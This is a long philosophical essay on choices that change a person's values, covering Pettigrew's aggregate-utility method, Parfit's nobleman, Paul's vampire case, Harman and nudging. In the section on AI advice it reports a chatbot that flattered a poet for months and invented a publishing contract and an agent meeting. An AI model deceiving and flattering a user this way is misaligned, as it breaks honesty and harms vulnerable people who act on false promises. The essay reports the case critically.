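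This suggests that people recommend intuition where they think it makes a choice authentic. However, the recommendations correlated even more strongly with judgements of each method's reliability (0.88 and 0.91), and the comparison covered only twelve kinds of decision. The later experiments provide stronger evidence. In the third, with 631 participants, Oktar and Lombrozo gave the intuitive and the deliberate decision-maker equally good evidence, and participants still judged the intuitive one more authentic. The fourth and fifth, with 177 and 526 participants, varied the importance of authenticity to a decision. When authenticity was more important, people recommended intuition more strongly and were less willing to endorse advice from a human expert or an AI system, but they did not recommend deliberation any less.

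The participants' idea of authenticity does not seem to be Paul's, which requires a chooser to deliberate by imagining each future carefully. The wine student also has reason to be wary of the participants' idea, because in the first week her gut feeling is that the smooth, fruity wine is best. If being authentic meant trusting that feeling, she could not authentically aspire to anything better.

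People can also prefer intuition without gaining accuracy from it. In the first study in *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* (2026), 401 people reported that they preferred intuition for judging strangers and felt more confident in it. In the second, 380 users of a quiz app watched short videos of strangers and made 21,739 judgements about their personalities, some by intuition and some by deliberation. The two methods were equally accurate. Intuition was quicker, but speed matters less when choosing a husband than in a quiz.

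### Drifting on an AI system's advice

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI advice can lead people to drift or convert while they appear to be opting. A system might rank careers for a student and present one as the most suitable. It can estimate her chances of admission or employment, but not what it will mean to become the person who has that career. If she lets the ranking settle both questions, she may choose from the list without considering what she is giving up or how her values might change. She then drifts from one recommended step to the next. Ji also worries that quick, confident advice cuts short the slow trial and error that aspiration requires, especially for people who have few other advisers and could not easily recover from a mistake.

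Ji describes converting as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert feels compelled but need not be under pressure from anyone.

The evidence is thin. Ji describes one case in detail, that of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and a 30 percent royalty, and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji's other main example is an unnamed student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, then finds that AI has also changed the market for junior programmers. Otherwise, Ji relies on philosophical argument and other people's research.

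The guard's story shows that a chatbot can build false hope over months, but he was acting on invented facts, and a dishonest human publisher could have misled him in much the same way. The student's difficulty comes from AI's effect on the job market, and she might have faced it without asking an AI for advice. To test Ji's claim, researchers could follow people who plan their careers with and without AI advice, and periodically ask them which alternatives they considered and whether they noticed when a step became hard to reverse.

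People may resist an AI system's recommendations, since Oktar and Lombrozo's participants gave them less weight when authenticity mattered more. But a person who is drifting does not realise she is making a big decision, so she may never think to resist. Ji proposes that AI systems should state which values their recommendations assume and what they cannot predict, and that institutions should keep records of those assumptions so that people can revisit decisions that go badly.

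A person could drift this way without being deceived. Suppose an app chose a bottle for the wine student each week, based on her ratings of the previous ones. She would accept every recommendation freely and enjoy most of them. After a year she might still like only smooth, fruity wines, without having decided to stop learning about other kinds. She could avoid this by asking the app, every few weeks, for a wine that her teacher admires but she will probably dislike.

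## A nobleman who expects to lose his ideals

The wine student hopes that her tastes will change, but the man Parfit (1973) describes in *Later selves and moral principles* expects his values to change and dreads it. He is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, telling her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

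The young man may know all the facts, including how the peasants live, what the estates are worth, and how comfortable landowners think and feel. Like the commuter who would grow fond of rain, he can write down both his present values and the ones he expects to have later. The standard method will give a different answer for each set, and he still has to decide which to use.

He also cares about more than what his own life will be like. He thinks that justice requires him to give up the land, and he might say that this settles the matter. But his older self may think just as sincerely that he owes the land to his children. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives a modern version of the conflict. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have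 the money.

### Four simple answers

The simplest answer is that a person should use the values he has when he chooses, but this sounds foolish when only his tastes will change. Suppose Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it at ninety, so he should refuse. Present tastes can also lead someone to refuse what he would later enjoy. Pettigrew's brother joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it.

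Erik cares about pleasure at both ages, and only the source of his pleasure changes. The nobleman, by contrast, wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops wanting them to have it. Parfit wrote that his own youthful wish to be a poet "was not conditional on its own persistence", and the same is true of many moral and political commitments. This gives the nobleman a reason, which Erik lacks, to ignore his later wishes. But if a person should always act on his present values, he may disregard whatever he will value later, even if he adopted his present values last week and will live with the result for fifty years.

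Someone could instead judge each part of a life by the values of the self who lives it. On this view the nobleman should probably keep the estates, since the man who owns them will be glad to have them. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. The view would recommend any change, however drastic, that produced a slightly more satisfied person. It also gives the wrong answer about Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will no longer care about it once she has finished. She will never have what she wants while she still wants it, yet writing the book would not be irrational.

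A third answer is to follow one's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person deciding whether to adopt a child prefers to remain childless but would rather be someone who preferred parenthood. On this view, the person should adopt. But higher-order preferences often change too. The young nobleman wants to remain a socialist, but when he is older he is relieved to have grown out of it. A third level of preference might settle the conflict, but that could change as well. Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should have authority over lower ones. Someone who watches reality television and wishes she preferred Virginia Woolf can remove the conflict by changing what she watches or by dropping the wish.

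The last simple answer is that one set of values is correct, and people only change their opinions about what it contains. A person's utility for an outcome is then her best estimate of its true value. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and thinks the true value of army life is equally likely to be 9 or 1. Her utility for enlisting is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. By thirty she will be 90 percent confident of one figure or the other, so her utility will be either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is 5, so her present estimate already takes her later opinions into account.

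Unlike Effie, the nobleman knows which way his opinion will change. If he expects comfort to corrupt his judgement, he can ignore the older man's view, just as someone who has eaten magic mushrooms can ignore the conviction she will soon have that she is floating in outer space. If he thinks the older man may be wiser, he should treat that view as evidence, the way he would treat a thoughtful friend's. In both cases he acts on his present beliefs about what is valuable, after taking his later ones into account.

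Pettigrew finds this solution beguilingly simple but thinks it requires too many objective facts. He agrees that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but doubts that there is also a fact about whether physics is a better pursuit than music, and by exactly how much. His doubt seems right about careers but is less convincing about the nobleman, since whether the peasants have a just claim to the land does not look like a matter of taste. If they do have a just claim, he should give them the land whatever he later comes to want.

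### Aggregate utility

Pettigrew's own proposal treats the person's selves at different times as a group that has to make a joint decision. In such cases, Pettigrew writes, he should regard himself as "a corporate entity, a collective". The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible states. Each one specifies how the world will go and what the person values at each time.
2. Within each state, take the utility that each self assigns to that world, and multiply it by that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
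3. Add the results to get the aggregate utility of the state.
4. Work out each act's expected utility in the standard way, using these aggregate utilities, and choose an act with the highest.

As a formula, with W for the way the world goes in state S:

V(A) = Σ p(A > S) × [α₁u₁(A & W) + α₂u₂(A & W) + … + αₙuₙ(A & W)]

u₁ to uₙ are the person's utilities at successive times in state S, and α₁ to αₙ are the weights. Both can differ from state to state, because different choices can produce different later selves. If her values never change, every u is the same, and the formula gives the same result as ordinary expected utility.

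In Pettigrew's view, the chooser should always use her current probabilities, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true and none can complain if she uses her best current estimate. Her selves share no such aim in what they value. If one member of a group decided for everyone using only his own values, the others could call this unfair, and Pettigrew thinks past and future selves could make the same complaint.

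He uses a weighted average because he thinks a group's values should lie no further from its members' values than necessary. Suppose three friends value an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group value of 1 would be a bad compromise, because 4 is closer to each friend's value.

To see the method at work, take a woman who is deciding whether to adopt, with invented numbers. She now values parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 7. If she adopts, she will come to value parenthood at 9. If she doesn't, she will still value childlessness at 7. Let a be the weight on her present self, and ignore her past. Adoption then scores

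4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

and remaining childless scores 7a + 7(1 − a) = 7. Adoption wins when a is below 0.4. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, it scores only 6.5, so she should stay childless even though she would be a happy parent.

That calculation assumes she is certain how she will change. If parenthood has a 30 percent chance of leaving her values unchanged, adoption scores 0.7 × (9 − 5a) + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 − 3.5a. Adoption now has the higher score only if a is below about 0.14. She can estimate such probabilities from parents' testimony, as in Pettigrew's fine-graining response to Paul, though Paul's objection about authenticity would still apply.

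The formula has other uses. Pettigrew has based a test for nudges on it, and anyone writing a formal objective for an AI system that can change its users' preferences must also decide whose preferences count.

### Regretting either choice

Pettigrew leaves the later parent's opinion of childlessness out of the calculation, whether she would value it at 2 or at 8, because she will not be living that life. This has an odd consequence in a case that Bykvist raised in 2006, in which someone knows that whether he marries or stays single, he will prefer the other life.

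One of them can still have higher aggregate utility. Suppose he is indifferent now. As a husband he would value marriage at 6 and single life at 7. As a bachelor he would value single life at 3 and marriage at 5. He should marry, because he would value his actual life at 6 as a husband and at only 3 as a bachelor.

Pettigrew defends this with a story about two pills. The first makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. After either pill, the diner will prefer chocolate, but it is obviously better to eat a sorbet she loves than an ice cream she hates.

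For the same reason, Pettigrew thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning, because it compares the two outcomes from the point of view of only one later self. The chooser should compare how each later self would value her own life, and should also count what she values now. This is persuasive for choices of dessert, but harder to accept when the regret is moral. If the nobleman would later be ashamed of keeping the land, his shame would be evidence about the choice, and he would have a reason to take it seriously even if giving the land away would have made him ashamed of something else.

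### Putting two selves on one scale

The woman's figure of 0.4 depends on writing her present and later values on the same scale. As with the durian tasters' scores, a different scale would describe the later parent's preferences just as well, but it would change the answer:

| Later parent's value for parenthood | Score for adoption | Adoption wins when a is below |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (scale shrunk to 0.8) | 7.2 − 3.2a | 0.06 |
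| 9 (original scale) | 9 − 5a | 0.40 |
| 13.5 (scale stretched by 1.5) | 13.5 − 9.5a | 0.68 |

Moving the zero point also changes the result. If she subtracts 2 from everything on the later parent's scale, parenthood is worth 7 to that parent and adoption can never score higher than childlessness. In 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs objected that people may be unable to compare utilities across their different selves, much as economists have long doubted that they can compare utilities between people. If Briggs is right, the formula has no definite result.

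Pettigrew considers several ways of setting a common scale. One comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who suggested that a person can imagine being in other people's positions, with their values, and rank the results. She might judge that being Ben with a cold is worse than being Camille with a broken window. Using this method for a future self requires accurate empathy with that self, and Paul denies that people have this before a transformative experience.

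Another rule assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his 0, which moves his other outcomes closer to 1, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises although he enjoys it no more than before.

A more promising idea is to look for things whose value has not changed. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job, may expect to like chocolate ice cream as much after police training as before it. But if she comes to love police work, she will value the whole life of a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream more than she does now. At most, the difference in value between that life and the same life with vanilla will stay the same, which fixes the unit of the later scale but does not fix its zero point.

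Pettigrew settles on what he calls the matching intervals solution, in which a person compares how much her valuation of one outcome has changed with the gap between her valuations of two outcomes at a single time. The adopting woman might eventually judge that parenthood has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between ordinary parenthood, at 4, and parenthood with constant money worries, at −1. That gap is 5, so parenthood is now worth 9 on her earlier scale. She might also judge that childlessness has fallen by 5, from 7 to 2. These two judgements are enough to convert her later scale to her earlier one. If she later scored parenthood at 100 and childlessness at 30, she could convert any later score by dividing it by 10 and subtracting 1.

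This partly answers Briggs, since people do seem able to make rough comparisons of this kind. "I used to mind missing a party about as much as I now mind missing bedtime" makes sense. But a person can best make the comparison after she has changed, when she remembers her old values and has the new ones, and the woman has to choose before then. She could ask parents who once felt as she does to make the comparison for themselves, and use their answers as evidence. Their answers would be approximate, and their memories of what they used to value might be unreliable. If she can narrow the later value only to between 7.2 and 13.5, she can conclude that adoption is the better choice if a is below 0.06 and the worse one if a is above 0.68, but she can't tell which is better if a is between those limits.

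### How much weight the later self deserves

Pettigrew thinks that rationality sets very few limits on the weights, so he offers considerations for people to reflect on. Equal weights can favor accepting oppression over fighting it, even though they look fair. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society and can either work to reform it or teach herself to like it. Her past and present selves value the unreformed society at 2, and her later self would value it at 9 if she learned to like it. All three selves value the reformed society at 4. With equal weights, learning to like the unreformed society scores (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3 and reform scores 4, so she should learn to like it.

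The case matters because people do adapt in this way, though usually to less sinister surroundings. Pettigrew cites work by Bardi and colleagues on how people's values come to fit their occupations. He takes it to show that police training itself changes recruits' values, and that the kind of person who applies does not fully explain the change.

He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, counting only values that bear on the decision, and more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and beliefs. The nobleman can then give the landowner some consideration without letting him decide. Suppose the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values keeping it at 20 and giving it away at 0. If the young man's weight is 0.8 and the older man's is 0.2, giving the land away scores 8 and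 keeping it scores 4.

A fixed weight would be a problem if the older man became greedier. If he valued keeping the land at 60, a weight of 0.2 would give that option a score of 12, and it would win. Discussing Fernando, Pettigrew replies that a more extreme later self is also more distant, so his weight falls and the two changes balance out. This works only if the weight falls fast enough. The nobleman's would have to drop from 0.2 to below about 0.14, and distance alone doesn't guarantee that.

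Past selves can matter too. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who stayed home to study while her friends went bowling, and for years wanted to be a musician. She has just lost that ambition and wants to study physics. Pettigrew argues that if her earlier selves made real sacrifices from which she now benefits, she owes it to them to give their wishes some weight. This argument gives the older nobleman little reason to honor his younger self's wishes, because the young man gave up nothing that benefits him when he signed away land he had not yet inherited.

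The weights raise a further difficulty because the present self chooses them. The older nobleman would give more weight to his own values and less to those of the young socialist. Pettigrew rejected higher-order preferences partly because they change along with ordinary ones, and weights that depend on closeness to the present self will change too. Pettigrew accepts this. His method is a way for the person choosing now to take his other selves into account, but those selves need not agree that he has done so fairly.

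### Paying twice, and other objections

Someone whose weights change can end up paying for nothing. The young nobleman might pay a lawyer to draw up the document, and the older one might pay another to undo it. He would then own the estates, just as he would have without the document, but he would have spent two lawyers' fees. Arif Ahmed made this kind of objection in 2018 to Parfit's view that people may care less about later selves to whom they are less closely connected. Ahmed argued that people who discount the future on this basis can make choices that leave them worse off by any standard, and that this makes them irrational.

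Pettigrew accepts that changing preferences can lead someone to pay twice and end up where they started, but denies that this makes the preferences irrational. Suppose a friend offers someone theatre tickets. In the morning she pays a little to get *Hamilton* instead of *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon she changes her mind and pays to switch back. A person who had preferred *In the Heights* all day would have saved the money. But if the friend had offered the choice only in the morning, that person would have done worse by the first person's morning preferences. No fixed set of preferences does better in every situation. Pettigrew's reply is convincing about the nobleman, who could avoid paying twice only by giving up his ideals early or by making sure he never loses them.

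Sarah Moss raised a different worry, that a person's present utilities may already reflect how much she cares about her other selves, leaving nothing to aggregate. Pettigrew answers that what someone values at a given time is a real feature of her mind, distinct from the combined values she should use to decide. The nobleman loves equality now and will love his estates later, and he can't work out how much weight to give that later love just by looking at how much he loves equality. Defenders of the preference-first conception will not accept Pettigrew's distinction.

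The most technical objection comes from Matthias Hild, who showed that a method like Pettigrew's can give different answers depending on how finely people describe the outcomes. Suppose Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura would enjoy a biography of the president (3) and hate a political drama (−5), and Noni has the opposite tastes. Each is 75 percent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. If they average these values, they get 1 and should go. If they first average their values for each kind of film, both kinds come out at −1, and they should stay at home.

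Pettigrew constructs the same reversal for a man deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. Adoption beats remaining childless by 2 to 1 when it is described simply as becoming Sophie's parent, but loses by 0 to 1 when the description also includes her temperament and how his beliefs and values would change as he learned about it.

His solution is to use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible selves cares about. The nobleman can probably write one, because he knows what landowners care about. But a person who is about to gain a new sense may not know what her later self will care about, so she cannot tell whether her description is detailed enough. This is a serious limit, because the method is least reliable when a choice is transformative in both of Paul's senses.

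### Whether the older man is someone else

The young nobleman asks his wife to regard the older man as a different self. Parfit thinks this way of talking can be more than a figure of speech. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. A man of fifty may remember nothing of a certain day in his youth and still be continuous with the boy who lived it. Parfit compares a person's life to a nation's history, which people divide into periods, such as medieval England, when the connections between the periods are weak enough.

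The comparison helps to explain the wife's position. Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. One exception is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one. But addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the older nobleman's. His wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man she married and thinks that only he could have released her. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes her attitude more plausible.

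Her attitude would be hard to maintain in the rest of her life. If her husband is not the man to whom she made this promise, she might wonder whether he is the man she married, or the one who owes his old debts. *Parfit and the Russians*, published in Analysis in 1989, concludes that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows and that his world might be much harder to live in. Pettigrew needs to claim less than Parfit does, because he can accept that the two men are the same person and use their weak connection only as a reason to give the older one less weight.

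The philosopher Rebecca Chan discusses transformation in terms of practical identity, the idea that McQueen applied to Julia, the doctor. Someone can lose a practical identity while keeping her body, her memories and her name. This fits the nobleman well, since he says he cannot survive losing his socialism. But it doesn't follow that his present values should take priority. If the later landowner really is someone else, then the young man is giving away another person's inheritance, and he needs a reason that doesn't depend on the land being his. His wish to remain true to himself would not be such a reason, though the peasants' claim to the land might be.

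Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), found that people treat moral traits as more central to identity than memories or tastes. In a later study, they asked relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person, and to what degree. Moral changes were the strongest reason patients seemed like someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect. This suggests that many people would side with the nobleman's wife, and would be less inclined to see someone who only learned to like wine as a different person.

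The direction of the change matters as well. In *Personal Change and the Continuity of the Self* (2017), Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels found that people thought improvements would disrupt their identity less than changes for the worse. Getting worse was especially disruptive for people who expected to improve. According to the Brains Blog's introduction to a symposium on similar work by Kevin Tobia, this effect may influence judgements about dementia and about whether an advance directive (instructions a patient leaves for her later care) still applies.

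The nobleman's document is much like an advance directive. It is risky to settle his case by asking whether he is still the same man, because people's answers can depend on whether they think he has changed for better or worse. A socialist will probably see the older man as a ruined version of the younger one, while a conservative may see someone who has grown up. If their judgments about identity depend partly on which values they think are better, they can't use those judgments to show whether the younger or the older man's values should decide.

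## Becoming a vampire because every vampire approves

The nobleman can describe the values he expects to end up with, and he despises them. The chooser in Paul's best-known example can't imagine the life she is considering, but everyone who already lives it is delighted. In *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), an essay published by Oxford University Press, a woman has one chance to become a vampire. The bite would be painless and the change permanent. She would gain immortal strength and new senses and look wonderful in everything she wore. She would also drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. All her friends, whose lives and interests used to resemble hers, have already become vampires and urge her to join them. They tell her, "I'd never go back, even if I could," but they can't explain why to a human.

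The bite would transform the woman both epistemically and personally, and Paul asks whether the human's assessment or the vampire's should decide.

The friends' reports look like excellent testimony. The friends were like her before they changed, which largely answers Moss's worry about reference classes, and no disappointed friend is missing from the sample. But she still has to work out what she can conclude from their agreement.

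### Two explanations of the same approval

Vampires may approve of being vampires because the life is good for people like her, or because the bite makes people approve of it, whatever it is like. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) calls changes that leave people happier with whatever they have become "preference capture".

Milder versions may be common. In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett pointed out that people come to prefer what they have chosen, and wondered whether the effect is stronger when they could not have known what they were choosing. David Rand argued that anyone who believes in natural selection can predict that they will be glad to have had a child, since otherwise humans would have died out. If he is right, parents would tend to be glad whether or not parenthood was good for them, so their gladness is weaker evidence that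 it was.

Suppose the woman starts by thinking that vampire life is equally likely to be good or bad for her. If the bite guarantees approval, all twenty of her friends will recommend it in either case, and

P(good | all approve) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Her vampire friends' praise gives her no evidence about whether she should become a vampire, even if two hundred of them offer it. It doesn't show that she should stay human either, because uninformative praise is not evidence that a vampire's life is bad.

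Now suppose the bite doesn't change people's judgement, and each vampire independently approves with probability 0.9 if the life is good and 0.2 if it is bad. One friend's approval then raises the chance that the life is good from 50 percent to about 82 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.55), and twenty approvals make it nearly certain that the life is good.

In practice she would not know which kind of bite it was. If she gives a 10 percent chance to the kind that guarantees approval, and considers it equally likely whether the life is good or bad, the results are:

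| Friends asked, all approving | Chance that the life is good | Chance that the bite guarantees approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 17% |
| 3 | 88% | 23% |
| 20 | 68% | 65% |
| 50 | 51% | 98% |

After the third friend, more agreement makes her less confident. On these assumptions, one vampire in ten would dislike being a vampire even if the life is good, so fifty approvals in a row are very unlikely unless the bite causes vampires to approve. Mary could trust unanimous reports about the mystery box because nothing suggested that looking inside had changed what people valued.

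Someone might object that the two explanations are compatible. If a life is good for a person whenever she likes it, then a bite that makes her like being a vampire also makes vampire life good for her. The calculation does need a standard of goodness that the bite can't alter, such as the woman's present values. But anyone who rejects every such standard would also have to welcome a drug that made people content with anything.

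### When "I'll be glad I did it" fails

The friends are in effect telling the woman that she will be glad she did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a prediction like this is a good reason to act. In her first example, it seems to be. She could work on a paper this evening or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should.

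Harman quickly sets aside two kinds of case in which the reasoning is plainly bad. In one, a drug warps someone's perceptions so that she makes disastrous choices and is delighted with them, but her gladness is unreasonable. In the other, an expedition turns up misleading evidence that convinces the explorer she has made an important discovery, so her gladness rests on a mistake.

In the harder cases, people are glad of their choice, reasonable and well informed. For example, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a child now. She knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, even though waiting would give her a better education and make her a better-prepared mother. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

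To find the mistake, Harman states a principle that would justify the girl's reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if a person reasonably believes that she will later have a certain reasonable preference, and that she will then be no worse informed and no worse at evaluating things, she should have that preference now.

A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs aim at the truth and a person can therefore treat a better-informed future self as an expert. But preferences can reasonably change without the person learning anything. The mother loves a particular child, which makes it reasonable for her to prefer the world that contains him, even if she admits that things would have gone better overall had she waited. The fourteen-year-old does not yet love him, so she cannot infer that the preference is reasonable now from the fact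 that it will be reasonable later.

A simpler explanation of the girl's mistake is that she will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits she will love the child she has later. Harman agrees that this shows something has gone wrong, but denies that it explains what. Having a child at fourteen is unreasonable, yet people often take "I'll be glad either way" to mean that both options are reasonable. The girl can't settle the matter by comparing how glad each option would make her, either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad to have had the fifth child and only mildly glad to have been prudent, but not having the child is still the better choice.

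The vampire case is closer to Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Harman doesn't mind being what others would call lazy and wimpy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those changes. She rejects the argument that she should join because she would later be glad she had. Her reason is that what it is reasonable to want can change with a person's character, as well as with the people she loves.

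The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that Harman had refuted the principle only for preferences that come from love. Harman replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe it for other preferences. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the recruit would be wrong to join. The recruit might be glad because the army really had been good for her.

Harman's account of the good cases suggests how to tell when future gladness supports a choice. Working on the paper is the better option, which explains both why the person deciding should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her future gladness is therefore evidence that working on it is better. Gladness is not good evidence if it would come from attachment to a particular person, or from her inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. A vampire who can no longer think of her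 human self as herself is in the second position, so her refusal to go back is weak evidence that she was right to accept the bite.

### Preferring what one cannot undo

The friends can't go back to being human, which is a further reason to be cautious about their approval. A vampire who used to love the beach and now finds sunlight vulgar may have stopped wanting sunlight because she can't have it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster calls a preference formed this way adaptive.

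Calling a preference adaptive can sound like calling the person deluded, and Barnes criticises people who use the label to dismiss deaf people's gladness that they are deaf. Harman doesn't consider that gladness misguided either, and denies only that it shows deafness is as good as hearing. Similarly, the woman can accept that her friends may be reasonable to prefer being vampires, while thinking that their preference may still be a poor guide for her.

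In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. Her main example is a woman who becomes a deferential wife and mother without autonomously choosing that role. Once she has changed, a deferential life may be better for her than an independent one, but her younger self might still have been better off changing in some other way.

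Suppose that, on a common scale with invented scores, life as a vampire is worth 8 to her and a return to human life would be worth 3. Before the bite, she could instead have trained as a doctor and come to love a life worth 9. She is then right not to want to go back, but accepting the bite was still a mistake. Her friends' recommendation bears only on whether a vampire should remain one. Terlazzo's argument is weakest where it compares 8 with 9, because this means comparing the values of two different later selves, which Briggs doubted anyone could do.

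### Nudges that produce their own approval

Governments and employers also change what people want, usually by gentler means. In a 2008 book, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended *nudges*, which change how a choice is set up without removing any options. For example, an employer might enroll employees in a pension they can leave. Thaler and Sunstein aimed to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

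Many nudges pass this test easily. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes a forgetful heart patient who is glad to get text messages about his medicine, and a smoker who has long wanted to quit and does so because of the pictures on the packet. Both wanted the result beforehand. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70 percent said they did, so cases like the smoker's are probably common.

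The test works less well when people have no preference beforehand. In another of Sunstein's examples, a woman's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she likes it. In a parallel world her default is an expensive plan with generous cover, and she likes that. Sunstein concedes that the test can't show which default is better, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks it can rule out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts the salad first and a customer takes it but dislikes it, the nudge fails the test. To choose among the nudges that remain, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

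But the test rules out less as nudges change people more, and it would rule out nothing if a nudge guaranteed approval. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think comparing welfare directly might settle these cases, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

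Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, develops an objection from an earlier draft of that paper. He reads the test as hypothetical, concerning what someone would say after the nudge if she had all the evidence, unlimited time to think, and no biases. These conditions correct her mistakes but leave her new values in place. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted, so the nudge passes, even though the government steered him towards something he didn't want and he came to want it only as a result.

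Pettigrew argues that requiring the man's approval both before and after would not fix the test. He imagines a second man, who now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If this man adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. The nudge passes the revised test because he prefers parenthood both before and after, and he would slightly regret staying childless, but it would replace a life he now values at 120 with one he will value at 12.

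Harman leaves open whether a person should always perform an action if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. If Pettigrew's second man is possible, the answer seems to be no.

Pettigrew's replacement test uses aggregate utility, his weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. A nudge is legitimate if it leads to the option with the higher aggregate utility under both the weights the person uses before the nudge and those he uses afterwards. Suppose each man gives his present self a weight of ¾ before the nudge. For the second man, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. The first man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. For him, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. If he gives most weight to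 the parent he has become after adopting, adoption will still score higher, and the nudge passes.

That last verdict is awkward because cases like this made the original test look too permissive. It also doesn't depend much on the weights. If w is the weight on the later self, adoption scores 8 + 120w, which is more than 12 whenever w is above 1/30. The new parent's enthusiasm therefore decides the matter, regardless of how he came by it. A bite that made vampires value their lives at 128 would produce the same result. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to later selves they find alien, and none to those whose values they find morally abhorrent. But a woman who finds vampires merely strange would have to reduce her later self's weight almost to zero to avoid that result.

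Many people have never decided how much weight their later selves should get. Pettigrew also thinks a government may nudge these people only if it has strong evidence of how they would decide. Without that evidence, the nudge is wrong even if they endorse it afterwards on reflection, because it lets the government shape its citizens' ends, much as party propaganda in schools would. This safeguard seems to protect people better than the formula does, because later enthusiasm can't override it, however strong.

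### What would make later approval informative

The vampires' approval would be good evidence if they would probably not have approved had the life been bad. The woman can look for witnesses who meet that condition.

The most obvious people to ask are those who have changed and then changed back. Imagine a cure that restores a vampire's human values and leaves her memories intact. If she says she would accept the bite again, the bite's effect on her preferences can't be the reason. But if only miserable vampires take the cure, former vampires will make vampire life sound worse than it is. A cure that reached everyone by accident, say through the blood supply, would avoid that problem, although it might make people content to be human just as the bite made them content to be vampires. A potential recruit to the Army Reserves can get real evidence of this kind by asking people who left years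 ago, and have gone back to challenging authority, whether they would join again.

A few complaints from the vampires would also be better evidence that the life is good than unanimous approval. If 18 of the 20 friends approved and two complained, the bite could not be one that guarantees approval. On the earlier figures, the chance that the life is good would then rise from 68 percent to almost 100 percent.

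This reasoning is hasty if the bite could make nine in ten vampires approve however well or badly they live, because she should then expect about 18 approvals out of 20. She also needs to know which vampires complain. If those with damp coffins complain and those with dry coffins don't, the vampires' judgements still depend on how well they live. She has learned much less if the complaints are unrelated to anything in their lives.

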